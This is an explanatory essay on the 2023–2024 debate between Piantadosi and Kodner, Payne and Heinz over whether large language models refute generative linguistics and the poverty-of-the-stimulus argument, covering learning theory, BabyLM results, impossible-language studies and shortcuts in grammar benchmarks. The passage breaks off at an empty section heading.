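# Kodner, Payne and Heinz's reply to Piantadosi on language models and linguistic theory

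## What did Piantadosi claim, and what did Kodner, Payne and Heinz answer?

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), by the linguists Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, is a reply to Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), which first circulated as a preprint in March 2023, argued that large language models like ChatGPT had overturned the approach to language that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. Kodner and colleagues answered that these models are powerful tools but explain very little about how people learn or know a language.

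### The ideas in dispute

Generative linguistics is the research tradition Chomsky began. Generative linguists explain a language by writing an explicit grammar, a finite set of rules or principles that generates the language's sentences and excludes strings of words that speakers reject. They think this grammar is in the speaker's head, so they also have to explain how it got there.

They answer that children start with Universal Grammar, a hypothesised innate endowment, specific to language, that limits which grammars a child can acquire. The main argument for it, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children's input contains too little information to explain what they come to know, so part of that knowledge, or at least the limits on it, must be innate.

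The standard example is how English forms questions. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short pairs ("The dog is hungry", "Is the dog hungry?") could just as well conclude that the first "is" moves, and would then say "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" Generative linguists argue that children never settle on this rule because they consider only rules about hierarchical structure (how phrases nest inside other phrases), not rules based on word order alone.

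Hao (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or characters) and predicts the next one. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to do this from a very large amount of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody gives the network a grammar. Piantadosi traces the idea to Jeffrey Elman, who showed in 1990 that a small network could learn some linguistic structure from prediction alone. The main later addition is attention, which lets a word far back in the text influence the next prediction.

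### Piantadosi's case

Both sides agreed that ChatGPT writes fluent English. Piantadosi made the much stronger claim that a trained model *is* a theory of language, and a better one than generative linguists have produced.

To make this plausible he imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance (1/r) or with distance squared (1/r²). The physicist writes one formula that covers both:

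F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

and then looks for the value of α that fits the measurements best. If α comes out near 1, the first law is right; if it comes out near 0, the second is. Fitting a parameter and choosing between theories are here the same act. Piantadosi thinks the training of an LLM is the same kind of search over a vastly larger space of theories, except that nobody wrote the candidates in by hand and nobody can easily read off the winner. He grants that researchers do not deeply understand the representations inside the models. The theory, he says, is "certainly in there".

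He then goes through the principles that generative linguists thought a learner needed, and points out that engineers built none of them into LLMs. Binding principles determine which noun a word like "herself" can refer to, ruling out "I love herself". Island constraints limit which parts of a sentence a question word can be linked to, ruling out "What did you meet the man who broke?" Piantadosi interprets the test results as showing that LLMs handle most such phenomena anyway. When he asked ChatGPT to turn the accordion sentence into a question, it moved the correct "is" to the front.

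Piantadosi argues that LLMs also undermine the autonomy of syntax, the view that sentence structure forms a system separate from meaning. An LLM stores each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the same numbers encode both what the word means and where it can occur. Engineers made no effort to separate the two. Chomsky had also dismissed the probability of a sentence as an "entirely useless" notion, but LLMs rely on probabilities throughout.

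Piantadosi's most important claim for the poverty of the stimulus is that LLMs succeed although their learning architecture is "relatively unconstrained". He says outright that no "anything goes" model exists, because every learner has some inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. But he claims that an LLM's biases are weak and look nothing like Universal Grammar. He also admits that the models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child gets, and predicts that the gap will close.

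His last complaint is that generative linguists mostly do not implement their theories as working programs or compare them quantitatively with rival theories. He cites SyntaxGym, a public set of tests covering many of the constructions that syntacticians care about. A variant of GPT-2, a 2019 model, scored nearly 90% on it. Piantadosi knew of no entry from the minimalist grammarians, who work in the current version of Chomsky's framework. This is awkward for the field, even if one doubts that the tests measure what they should.

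Piantadosi expects several of Chomsky's emphases to outlive his specific theories: that cognitive structure is real, that the computations behind language are mental, and that the biases children bring to learning shape what they learn. He credits researchers in the tradition with documenting less widely spoken languages and with discovering classes of sentences, such as islands, that any theory has to explain. He thinks it likely that many languages are hierarchical and that a network that gets binding right contains some computation similar to a binding principle. But he denies that any of this had to be innate or that it takes the form generative syntax predicts.

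### The exchange of 2023 and 2024

Critics answered within weeks. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023), Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, argued that the models' learning biases differ too much from ours. The first version is dated 17 March, and a journal version appeared in *Biolinguistics* on 15 December. His evidence included patterns that recur across languages but that nothing in an LLM would lead one to expect. For instance, no known language has sound patterns that work like palindromes. Piantadosi answered that limits on memory or on processing sequences might explain this just as well as an innate grammar.

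Rawski and Baumont's one-page note "Modern language models refute nothing", posted the same month, accused Piantadosi of affirming the consequent. A model that worked as people do would behave as they do, but similar behaviour doesn't show that it works the same way. They added that the geocentric model of the solar system predicted planetary paths very well, while the heliocentric one "predicted worse, yet explained far more" (quoted in Fulton 2023, *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*). Piantadosi accepted the logical point but denied that it undermined his argument. He wrote that very little in science is deductive, and that when a theory predicts the data well, we have inductive grounds to believe it. That seems right, but the strength of those grounds depends on how many other mechanisms would have predicted the same data.

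In *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, Dan Milway first objected to Piantadosi's title. He argued that an approach is neither true nor false and so cannot be refuted, and he called the thesis a category error. Piantadosi replied that people speak of the refutation of behaviourism without confusion. Milway's better argument is about impossible languages, ones that no child could acquire in the normal way, such as a language whose rules count word positions. He pointed out that Chomsky's real objection to LLMs was that they would learn an impossible language just as easily as a possible one, and so cannot tell us what is special about the possible ones, not that they fail to produce grammatical English. Piantadosi replied that nobody had yet measured how much data the networks need for each kind. He also found it ironic that a field that had long called learning impossible now complained that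 it worked too well.

Kodner and colleagues posted their reply on 6 August 2023. They described their points as complementing and elaborating on those made by Katzir and by Rawski and Baumont. By the end of that summer, Piantadosi had added a postscript to his manuscript answering all these critics, and he kept it in the published version. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* came out on 5 July 2024 as a chapter in a volume honouring the linguist Dan Everett. Piantadosi kept the title but slightly softened the abstract. In a preprint version he had written that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness made by generative linguists, which he changed to "strong claims" in the book.

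Other researchers have since continued the argument. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject two extreme views, that LLMs have nothing to teach linguists and that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. They were still answering commentaries on that article in April 2026, in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026).

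### The reply from Stony Brook

Kodner, Payne and Heinz model learning themselves, and they think Piantadosi has misread what language models show. When they wrote their August reply, all three worked in the linguistics department and the Institute for Advanced Computational Science at Stony Brook University. Kodner builds computational models of language acquisition. Stony Brook University's page *Jordan Kodner* describes an interest in how children learn from small, variable and unreliable input, and in language technology for languages with little data. Payne, then on a graduate fellowship, appears in Kodner's publication list as co-author of a 2023 conference paper on how neural networks generalise patterns of word formation. Heinz works on the mathematics of learning and wrote the 2016 handbook survey of formal learning theories to which the reply refers readers.

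They make four arguments:

1. Children become fluent on several orders of magnitude less language than LLMs need, and learning from so little requires a constrained learner, so the models leave the poverty of the stimulus standing.
2. Similar behaviour does not show a similar mechanism, and LLMs tell us about the human language faculty roughly what aeroplanes tell us about how birds fly.
3. LLMs cannot be scientific theories of language, because a theory has to explain in terms that people can interpret, and the models only predict.
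4. To find out whether an LLM matches human ability, one first needs an account of what that ability is, and generative linguistics supplies it.

Kodner and colleagues concede a lot about LLMs. They call the models' capacity as language-processing tools "astounding" and expect further progress soon. They write that the field's outputs are useful to the general public for the first time since the 1950s and 1960s, and that the hype is "not completely unwarranted". They also accept that neural networks make successful predictive models, in the sciences as well as in engineering. But they object to moving from treating LLMs as tools to treating them as theories. Piantadosi agreed with their title that linguistics will thrive, but wrote in the postscript that the kind that thrives will be interdisciplinary and will take the power of learning seriously.

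### Colorless green ideas

One small example shows how the two sides can look at the same ten lines of text and see opposite things.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" (quoted in Konvička, *Colorless green ideas and the others*). He called them "equally nonsensical" (quoted in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously*, a 2007 web page of poems written around the line), but English speakers accept the first as a sentence and reject the second. They can't be relying on meaning, since neither string has any. They can't be relying on familiar word pairs either, since each neighbouring pair in the first string is absurd. Nothing is both colorless and green, for example, and ideas do not sleep. That leaves the sentence's structure, which, as Kodner and colleagues point out, is exactly that of "Fluffy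 orange cats sleep peacefully".

In early 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT why Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was interesting. ChatGPT gave the textbook answer that the sentence is grammatical but meaningless, which he assumed was mostly regurgitated. He then asked for ten more sentences "like this". The list began with "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and included "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully" and "Brown shimmering rabbits hop merrily".

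Kodner and colleagues objected that Chomsky's sentence is infelicitous, meaning that its words do not make sense together, while ChatGPT's sentences are merely rare. A unicorn can be blue and glittery, for example. They found only one pair that might count as nonsense, "clouds dream", and even that returned over a hundred thousand hits on Google. They also noticed that every sentence follows one template of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb, with a colour word first and nearly always a word for shiny second. The verbs also support their reading, since the elephants trumpet, the lions roar and the penguins waddle. ChatGPT had reproduced the explanation of Chomsky's point, but the sentences it produced to apply that point drifted back towards what is frequent.

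Piantadosi had noticed the weakness himself and attributed it to meaningless language being rare in the training data. Kodner and colleagues answered that this *was* Chomsky's point. Milway added that meaningless language is also rare in human experience, yet people can still produce it.

In the postscript, Piantadosi responded to the criticism, naming Milway and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had raised it in a video. They saw the output as a copied template, but he thought it was an achievement for ChatGPT to keep the grammatical form while changing every word. He took this as evidence that it had some knowledge of syntax and could separate it from meaning. ChatGPT did this without a separate syntactic component, so the behaviour does not require syntax to be autonomous in the mechanism. He also found it strange that critics called the output un-human-like "without even wondering"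 whether people would produce meaningless word pairs from the same prompt.

The template shows only a little about ChatGPT's grasp of syntax. To fill the slots, a system has to sort words into adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs, and ChatGPT did this without error. But five slots in a fixed order are a flat pattern, and a system could copy it without grasping how phrases nest inside other phrases, which is what generative linguists mean by structure. The task also differs from Chomsky's test, which is whether a speaker can tell grammatical nonsense from scrambled nonsense. Piantadosi cites earlier work by Pereira, Norvig, and Gulordava and colleagues as showing that statistical models can do that, and those results bear on Chomsky's 1957 argument far more directly than ChatGPT's sentences do.

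Piantadosi is right that his critics had no data for the human comparison. Milway's remark shows that people *can* write nonsense on purpose, but not what they would write if someone showed them Chomsky's sentence and asked for ten others like it. Many might well come up with purple clouds. But Piantadosi had not asked any people either, and his evidence was the first response to a single prompt, from a commercial system that its owner soon replaced.

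## Do language models show that grammar can be learned without innate constraints?

Kodner and colleagues say no, and first point out how little language children hear. A child hears at most about 10 million words a year, so a three-year-old has heard at most about 30 million. Most children that age know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens, roughly 10,000 times the three-year-old's total. Developers have since trained models on trillions.

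Kodner, Payne and Heinz argue that every learner has to go beyond its examples, and that many different grammars fit the same examples. A learner with little data and limited time, such as a child, can find the right grammar only by ignoring most of the others from the start. In their view, LLMs can't be a counterexample, because these models had thousands of times as much data as children. If engineers one day train a fluent model on as few words as a child gets, Kodner and colleagues expect the explanation to be that it has "non-trivial structural priors", a phrase they take from the linguist Marco Baroni.

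That last step makes the argument very hard to refute by experiment, since any success on small data would count as proof that the model had the right constraints. The argument therefore depends largely on what learning theory proves and how "constraint" is defined.

### What learning theory rules out

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples. Kodner and colleagues define a learning problem by a set of concepts C (here, languages), the sequences of examples, or data presentations, that the learner must handle for each concept, and the time and memory it may use. A presentation may contain only sentences of the language or also strings marked as wrong. An algorithm learns C if it arrives at c for every language c in C and every permitted presentation of c. A larger C requires more helpful data or more time, and no algorithm can learn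 every computable language from arbitrary data with feasible resources.

The classic result, which E. Mark Gold proved in 1967, concerns a learner that receives an endless sequence of grammatical sentences and guesses a grammar after each one. The learner is never told which strings are ungrammatical. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar and keeps it. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

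To see why, suppose the possible languages are one whose only sentence is "a", one with "a" and "aa", one that adds "aaa", and so on, plus an infinite language containing every string of a's. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits what it has heard will never reach the infinite one. A learner that instead jumps to the infinite language will get stuck if the real one is finite, because no sentence it hears can prove it wrong.

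Piantadosi complains that generative linguists treated results like this as proof that unrestricted learning is impossible. The syntax textbook he used as an undergraduate claimed to prove that parts of syntax must be innate. He answers with a 2007 result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, who showed that an ideal learner can learn any computable language from positive examples alone. This learner considers every computer program that could have produced the sentences so far and gives more weight to shorter ones.

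Kodner and colleagues point out two qualifications that Piantadosi leaves out. First, Chater and Vitányi require the learner to succeed only on data generated by a computable probability distribution, whereas Gold's negative result applies when sentences can come in any order. Gold had already shown that a similar restriction makes all computable languages learnable. Second, Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner has to perform uncomputable calculations. No algorithm can tell in general whether a given program will ever finish running, so no real machine or brain could be this learner.

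I don't think these two points weigh the same.

The assumption that speech comes from some computable process is mild, and it restricts the source of the speech rather than the learner. The uncomputable calculations are a far more serious problem, because they mean the proof shows only that learning is possible in principle, not whether a child could do it by age four. Chater and Vitányi themselves listed how quickly learners can converge as an open question.

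The impossibility results, however, apply to learners that must succeed on every language in an enormous class, whereas a child or an LLM only has to succeed on the languages people speak. Kodner and colleagues write that unconstrained feasible learning has as much chance as a perpetual motion machine. That is fair for the class of all computable languages, but the results don't establish how narrow the class has to be before learning becomes feasible.

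### How much data does a large space of grammars need?

Both sides agree that neural networks have biases. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. The networks included transformers, the design behind modern LLMs, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Transformers and LSTMs with attention apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks inferred the linear one. Since the networks were trained on the same data, their different preferences came from their architectures.

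Piantadosi still considered these biases weak. He argued that an LLM may use most of its training text to learn meaning and facts about the world rather than syntax, and that children have other sources of information about meaning. He also argued that a learner with a large hypothesis space does not necessarily need much data, because each bit of information can cut the likely hypotheses in half.

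His example for the halving argument was a program he built with Yuan Yang and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. It searches for short computer programs that could have generated the strings it sees, and it learned patterns such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ (some number of a's, then equally many b's and c's) that no context-free grammar, the standard formalism for nested phrases, can generate. Kodner, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang published a critique of it the same year. Piantadosi and Yuan Yang answered in *Reply to Kodner et al* that the critics had misdescribed the model as comparing probabilistic context-free grammars, which could not have learned such patterns. The critics had also shown that an n-gram model, which predicts from the last few symbols, scored well on the same measure. But they had tested it only on languages simple enough for an n-gram model to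 represent, and it failed on six harder ones.

The letter is convincing on those technical points, though they matter less for how children learn. The model needs very little data but a great deal of computation. It learns tiny artificial languages, and McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* that learning one takes between a minute and seven days. They add that running the model on a real corpus of 8.5 million words would be intractable.

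A standard result makes the same split visible. If a learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses, then the following number of examples m is enough for it to reach an error rate of at most ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of the |H| hypotheses is this inaccurate and still fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ gives the formula.

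For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, with ε and δ set to 0.05, the formula gives about 1,450 examples, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 14 more. A child who hears 10 million words a year hears that many sentences in a day. Piantadosi is therefore right that a huge hypothesis space does not by itself require a huge amount of data. But checking every hypothesis, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years. Kodner and colleagues have this search time in mind when they mention time as well as data. A good algorithm can use the structure of the space to avoid checking hypotheses one by one, so the calculation doesn't prove that every method is slow.

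The formula also assumes conditions that children don't have, namely independent examples, a label marking each one as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a correct hypothesis among those considered. Children mostly hear grammatical sentences without labels, and a grammar that permits every string of words is consistent with all of them. A learner that works with probabilities can avoid choosing such a grammar, because a grammar that permits more strings has to spread its probability more thinly and so predicts the actual sentences less well. This helps both LLMs and Yang and Piantadosi's program.

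The error rate is a bigger problem for the halving argument. A learner that is right about 95% of the strings it encounters may still be wrong about every question like the one about the accordion, if such questions are rare enough. Poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are about these rare cases.

Counting hypotheses also doesn't explain how LLMs generalise. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, the formula gives about 39 trillion examples, about 130 times the number of tokens the model was trained on. The formula gives only a sufficient number of examples, so GPT-3's learning from fewer doesn't contradict it, but the figure is useless as a guide. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the limits on which hypotheses a large network can represent matter much less than its soft preferences among them, and that this surprised even learning theorists.

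### Is every bias a Universal Grammar?

Piantadosi had suggested that engineers might improve training on small datasets by building in new architectural biases, or some of the cognitive limitations of human learners. Kodner and colleagues asked what these would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar" that he claimed to have refuted. Piantadosi called this "deeply mistaken". He agreed that language requires some principles, but wrote that the dispute is about whether they are innate, specific to language, and of the form that Chomsky and similar theorists proposed. He doubted that anyone could seriously claim that Universal Grammar was right because transformers work better than LSTMs.

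Piantadosi has the stronger argument here. One of the limitations he had in mind comes from Elissa Newport's 1990 "less is more" hypothesis, which fits his phrase about the cognitive limits of human learners. If a limited memory counts as Universal Grammar, nobody has ever denied Universal Grammar. A preference for short programs would help a learner with almost any kind of data, not just language. Learning theory shows that a learner needs some bias, but it doesn't show whether that bias is specific to language.

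Jeffrey Heinz, who co-wrote the reply, has since challenged this distinction. In a commentary with Jon Rawski, he argued that every learner has a hard limit, because it can only consider a fixed class of computable hypotheses, and that biases tied to a particular neural architecture are in a sense domain-specific. Futrell and Mahowald answered that this makes the terms trivial. In cognitive science, a learner is domain-general if its biases don't restrict it to learning language, and neural networks meet that definition. They accept that some human biases may be innate and specific to language, and reject only the view that the biases must be narrowly linguistic and categorical.

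*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) gives nativists a better objection. Companies and laboratories have tried a vast number of model designs and kept the ones that did well on language tasks, a process Chemla and Nefdt compare to natural selection. A transformer may have no grammar written into it, but it was hardly picked at random, so its success can't show that an arbitrary general-purpose learner would also succeed. To settle that, researchers would have to sample learners with no special bias towards language and train them on what children hear. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do so.

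This weakens Piantadosi's case but does not show that children have a Universal Grammar. Engineers could have chosen a design because it handles long sequences well, which is useful for much more than language.

### Training on a child's share of words

In 2023, Piantadosi expected that small changes to the architecture would be enough to close the data gap. Kodner and colleagues thought such progress was far from inevitable, because language engineers had always improved their systems by using more data. They hoped for a paradigm shift but did not count on one, and they thought that without it, engineers seeking the best scores would not use less data.

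The main test has been the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that started that year. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words, about a year of a child's input, or 100 million, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, compares the leading models from the first three rounds with related studies. The main benchmark, BLiMP, uses minimal pairs of sentences, and a model scores a point when it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would give a score of 0.50. PoSH-Bench has the same format but targets the constructions that feature in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments.

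| Model | Training words | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, first-round winner | 10 million | BLiMP | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT, second-round winner | 10 million | BLiMP | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT, second-round winner | 100 million | BLiMP | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | BLiMP | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 0.65 |

Individual people agree with the BLiMP answers about 90% of the time, and their pooled judgments agree 96% of the time. BLiMP also has flaws that let a model score well by using simple tricks, so the models' scores may overstate their knowledge of grammar. None of the third-round winners beat GPT-BERT on BLiMP.

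The scores partly support each side. Ten times as much text adds only five points to GPT-BERT's score, and Bazin and colleagues conclude that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. That fits Piantadosi's guess that ordinary syntax needs little data. But GPT-2 models barely beat chance at forming questions, and they did about as badly with 50 million words as with 10 million. Children reach adult-like syntax by about five, after roughly 50 million words. Networks trained on transcripts of speech to children also failed to follow the hierarchical rule for questions. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, in which networks with a more realistic training objective learned the hierarchical rule from data on which earlier networks had learned the linear one. But that study did not use child-directed speech.

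BabyLM models also have advantages over children. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on computation, so a model limited to 100 million words of text can process a billion words in training. The highest-scoring models can use the words on both sides of a gap, unlike a GPT-style model or a listener. Only about 10% of the text used to train the second-round winner was speech directed at children. However, children see, touch and talk to people, and the text-only models get none of that.

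Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor prove that children need a language-specific bias. Even a much better score would need careful interpretation. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological* (2026) points out that a model trained on so little data behaves mostly according to its inductive bias, which must then be justified separately as a claim about people.

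McCoy and Griffiths varied that bias deliberately. They defined a preference for languages that can be described with a few simple operations, such as joining and repeating, and used it to generate thousands of artificial languages. They then adjusted a network's starting parameters until it could learn new languages of this kind quickly. On 56 test languages, the resulting network needed about as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network. The adjusted network took at most two and a half minutes per language.

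The benefit almost vanished on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The network with the added bias scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The gap was wider with a thirty-second of the text and much smaller networks, which scored 51.2 and 57.4 respectively. So a neural network can have a strong bias and still be flexible, but this bias isn't what makes English learnable from little data. Researchers could use the same method to install a candidate Universal Grammar and see whether it helps more, which would test the question far more directly than anything in the 2023 exchange.

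The forecast about money held for the mainstream, since the leading LLMs still train on trillions of words, but small-data research has not stayed entirely marginal. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell, Gul and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth BabyLM round with a multilingual track. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power had raised $1 billion. Kodner and colleagues had written that large, well-funded teams were not yet investing in small data to anywhere near the same extent as in enormous data. That is still true, though $1 billion is a substantial investment. The funding reflects what investors expect and doesn't show whether a model can learn grammar from 30 million words.

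### Impossible languages

In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether any biases LLMs have resemble ours by training small GPT-2 models on English and on impossible variants of it. Every variant was harder for the models to learn than real English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the study, attribute this to biases that suit language but aren't specific to it, such as a preference for patterns that keep related words close together.

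Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, interpret the same results as a failure of the models. The models had real trouble only with versions that shuffled the words, either at random or in a different fixed order for each sentence length. A randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn, and the other kind amounts to many languages at once. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and Bowers and Mitchell think a model of human learning should have trouble learning those too.

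In Kallini's experiments, all the impossible languages were harder for the models to learn than the possible ones, but several were only slightly harder, so the disagreement is about how large a gap the theory requires. The results contradict Chomsky's claim that LLMs learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, but they don't show a limit anything like the one Universal Grammar is supposed to impose.

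A small experiment by Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, had similarly mixed results. GPT-2 learned reversed English much less well than normal English. But it learned the BabyLM text nearly as well as the unaltered version when the researchers placed negation according to whether a sentence had an odd or even number of words, a rule that depends on counting. LSTMs performed about the same in every condition. Wang and Ma trained each model only once per condition, so small differences could be due to chance.

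There is less evidence about people than one might expect. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. But those volunteers already had a first language, and Universal Grammar is a claim about how infants acquire theirs.

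## Does human-like output show human-like knowledge of grammar?

Most of the scores in this debate, including those from BabyLM, come from tests with minimal pairs. Kodner and colleagues object that a model can often pass such a test without the grammar it is meant to detect, and that even a model that passed a perfect test might not work the way people do.

### How the tests work

A language model gives a whole sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

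P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Researchers can't simply check whether a model gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, because rare words also lower a sentence's probability. In Futrell and Mahowald's example from GPT-2, "Snails died the old" has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable. A minimal pair avoids this problem by keeping nearly all the words the same. If two sentences differ only in "hasn't" and "haven't", the words before the verb contribute equally to both probabilities, and the comparison depends on the verb and what follows it.

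Alex Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP on this principle in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 grammatical phenomena. A program generated the sentences from templates, so the pairs within a set are nearly all alike in structure.

Kodner and colleagues looked through the pairs for subject-verb agreement, which are supposed to test whether a model can link a verb to a subject some distance away. In two-thirds of them, the subject is right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children". In the remaining third, another noun comes between the two, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes".

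The noun nearest the verb here is "senators", which is plural, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "haven't". An English speaker chooses "hasn't", knowing that "of most senators" belongs to a larger phrase whose main noun is "niece". But "niece" is also the first noun in the sentence, and in all of BLiMP's agreement items the correct verb agrees with the first noun. A model could therefore get every item right by matching the verb to the first noun, without representing how phrases nest.

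It's easy to write a sentence where this rule fails, such as "The senators' niece with the heavy skis hasn't descended the slopes." The leftmost noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, so both rules give "haven't". To get "hasn't", a model has to find the main noun of the subject.

### Principle A

Chomsky's Principle A, from 1981, concerns words like "herself" and "themselves". In the simplified version that Kodner and colleagues give, such a word must refer to the same thing as the closest eligible noun or pronoun in its sentence, where closeness depends on structure rather than word order. "I love herself" breaks the principle because "herself" has nothing to refer to. "I think she loves myself" breaks it because "she" is closer to "myself" than "I" is. "I think she loves herself" follows the principle.

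BLiMP has seven sets of pairs for this principle. In one of them, every sentence starts with a noun (sometimes after a word like "the" or "most") and ends with the reflexive, so the leftmost-noun rule works perfectly again. In another, the word after the reflexive ends in "-ing" in the correct sentence, and checking for that ending solves all but 13 pairs. In those 13, the supposedly correct sentence is an accidental copy of the wrong one, such as "Leslie imagined herself skated around the hospital".

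Zorro is a similar test with a simpler vocabulary, for models trained on speech to children. In its Principle A set, only the grammatical sentences contain the letters "ing".

Neural networks have exploited such accidents before. Kodner and colleagues mention networks that seemed to recognise skin cancer but were responding to rulers and surgical ink in the photographs. Other networks answered multiple-choice questions about pictures with 65.7% accuracy, and still got 52.9% when they were given only the answer options, without the picture or the question. Guessing would have given 25%. The linguists accept that the existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a model used it. They conclude only that a good score doesn't settle whether the model has human-like knowledge of grammar.

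### How far can simple tricks go?

Kodner pursued the point with three other researchers in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023). They compared very simple systems with BabyBERTa, a small transformer that Philip Huebner and colleagues had trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. They trained two 5-gram models, which look back only four items, on the same text, one using words and the other only parts of speech. The researchers also wrote a simple rule by hand for each set of pairs, such as "choose the sentence whose third-last word is 'the'".

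| System | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% | 60.72% |
| 5-gram model, words | 63.44% | 50.72% |
| 5-gram model, parts of speech | 57.59% | 37.93% |
| Hand-written rules | 93.97% | 84.35% |

At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro and 23 of the 67 in BLiMP. The researchers counted how often at least one of the two got a pair right, which was 83.43% on Zorro and 68.32% on BLiMP. They admit that this isn't a fair comparison with a single model. It is very generous to the 5-gram models, since two people flipping coins would have at least one right answer for 75% of the pairs.

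The hand-written rules show that both tests are full of accidental regularities, but I think the danger is smaller than they suggest. The skin cancer networks learned from labelled photographs that contained the rulers, so their training rewarded them for using rulers. A language model tested on BLiMP has only learned to predict ordinary text and was not trained on BLiMP pairs with the answers. It has no way of discovering that the third-last word matters, so the shortcuts to worry about are those that also work in ordinary text.

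Making the verb agree with the leftmost noun is one of these, because simple English sentences usually start with their subject. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that speech to children is mostly this simple. Almost every "himself" in it comes after "he" or a male noun phrase, with nothing else in the sentence that it could refer to.

BabyBERTa doesn't seem to have learned even the leftmost-noun rule. That rule would have scored 100% on the two BLiMP sets with a noun between subject and verb, but BabyBERTa scored 29% and 35.6%, far below chance. It was probably matching the verb to the nearest noun. These results count against BabyBERTa as a model of a child, but they also show that these two sets can reveal a model's failures.

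For a harder test, the researchers used LI-Adger, a collection of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. Each type has eight plausible sentences written by hand and rated by many native speakers. The researchers made 2,391 minimal pairs from these sentences, such as "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". All the neural models fell further short of people than they had on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were corrected for word frequency and sentence length. But it was trained on 100 million words, about 20 times as many as the BabyBERTa trained on speech to children.

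They then checked how much the judgments varied among the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but use different words. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.451 to 0.554. This suggests that the models were responding to particular words where people responded to structure. But some of the extra variation comes from the measure, because the models' scores were probabilities, which depend on word frequency and plausibility even in a model that knows the grammar perfectly.

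### Tests that block the shortcuts

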